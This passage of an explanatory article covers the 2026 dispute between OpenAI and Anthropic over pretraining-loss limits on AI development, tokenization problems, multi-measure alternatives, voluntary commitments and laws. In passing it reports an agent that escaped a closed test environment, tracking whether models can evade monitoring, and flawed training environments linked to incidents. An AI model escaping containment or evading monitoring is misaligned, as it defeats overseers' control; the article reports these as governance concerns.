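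Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

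### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

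The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
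|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

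Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately unrealistic example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in method.

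Third, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), his evidence is that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents.

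Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose both companies' models give a word a chance of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while a model that splits it into two tokens and gives each a chance of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second looks far closer to any limit. Measuring the loss per character of the same text would largely remove this problem. Larsen and his co-authors think an outside body could easily prepare a shared set of test data.

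Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the numbers. He connects this to Amodei's idea that a company should not use a frontier-advancing model to do AI research for a set number of days after training it.

### Do the two companies disagree about the danger?

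OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow, and both want limits. They have also accepted delays. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. Yet the two companies have no limit in common. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe cannot be the main obstacle, because a company that raised its estimate would still need to know what to measure.

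Pachocki and Kaplan seem to disagree about where the danger comes from. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, and that later methods mostly harness it. Kaplan thinks later training can add a great deal of capability and is more likely than pretraining to produce bad behaviour. This is partly a disagreement about risk, because it concerns what would reduce the risk. But experiments can help settle it much sooner than they could settle the odds of extinction.

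The gap is also narrower than it looks. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" as well, and acknowledged that his measure misses progress outside pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building models and to how well people monitor it, which is close to Kaplan's list. A limit on several measures might satisfy both companies, though each extra measure is one more thing they could disagree about.

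Self-interest may make the choice harder, because a limit on pretraining would constrain the company that depends on it most, while a limit on finished models would constrain whichever company has the best ones. But there is little sign that either company chose its measure out of self-interest. OpenAI's pretraining has recently improved quickly, so its own proposal could constrain the company fairly soon.

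Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its flaws, if a reasonable outsider judges compliance, because it would buy some time and companies could improve the rule later. They worry that companies would keep finding better training methods and save them up, so progress would leap ahead once the limit ended. They also think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into researchers better than any human.

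People can accept the same numerical limit for different reasons. Some drivers accept a speed limit of 30 to protect children, and others to keep the street quiet. But drivers can at least agree on what a speedometer measures, and the police stop those who ignore the limit.

### What they have agreed, and what they have not

| Kind of rule | What companies have accepted | Who stands apart | What remains unsettled |
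|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures: testing, disclosure and outside access | Published frameworks under the Seoul commitments; the EU code; audits under the accord; employee-like access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Meta on the EU code; most Chinese developers on the Western agreements | How much evaluators may see and publish |
| Limits on misuse | A similar threshold for biological weapons among the Frontier Model Forum's members, and an emerging one for cyberattacks | Developers outside the Forum | What counts as "significant" help, and compared with what |
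| Thresholds for stopping | Each company's own, under the Seoul commitments | Zuckerberg and Huang reject a coordinated slowdown | The measure, the level, the judge and the penalty |

The companies agree less as the rules become more burdensome, and a threshold for stopping could make a company lose its lead. Beliefs about risk also matter in the last row of the table. Altman and Kaplan are arguing about how to measure a limit that Zuckerberg does not think the industry needs, so Meta would not join even if they settled on a measure.

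The pattern also partly supports the objection to incompletely theorized agreements. Companies can test models together without saying what the tests are for. But to set a threshold for stopping, they have to decide whether they are guarding against a model that is too intelligent, one that people cannot monitor, or one that is doing too much of the research. Each of these could require a different limit.

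### When companies will not agree

Laws can bind companies that refuse to sign voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it accepts the code, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but now has to follow it. Although the Trump administration dislikes regulation, it restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice during the summer of 2026, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

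Laws also have gaps. A company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, and no single country can bind every developer. Newton points out that nobody can yet enforce a limit on how capable models become, and that the US government opposes such a limit.

Legislators also have to decide which models a law covers. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Faisal reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Training methods have improved so quickly that some of the law's duties could fail to cover some of the world's most capable models.
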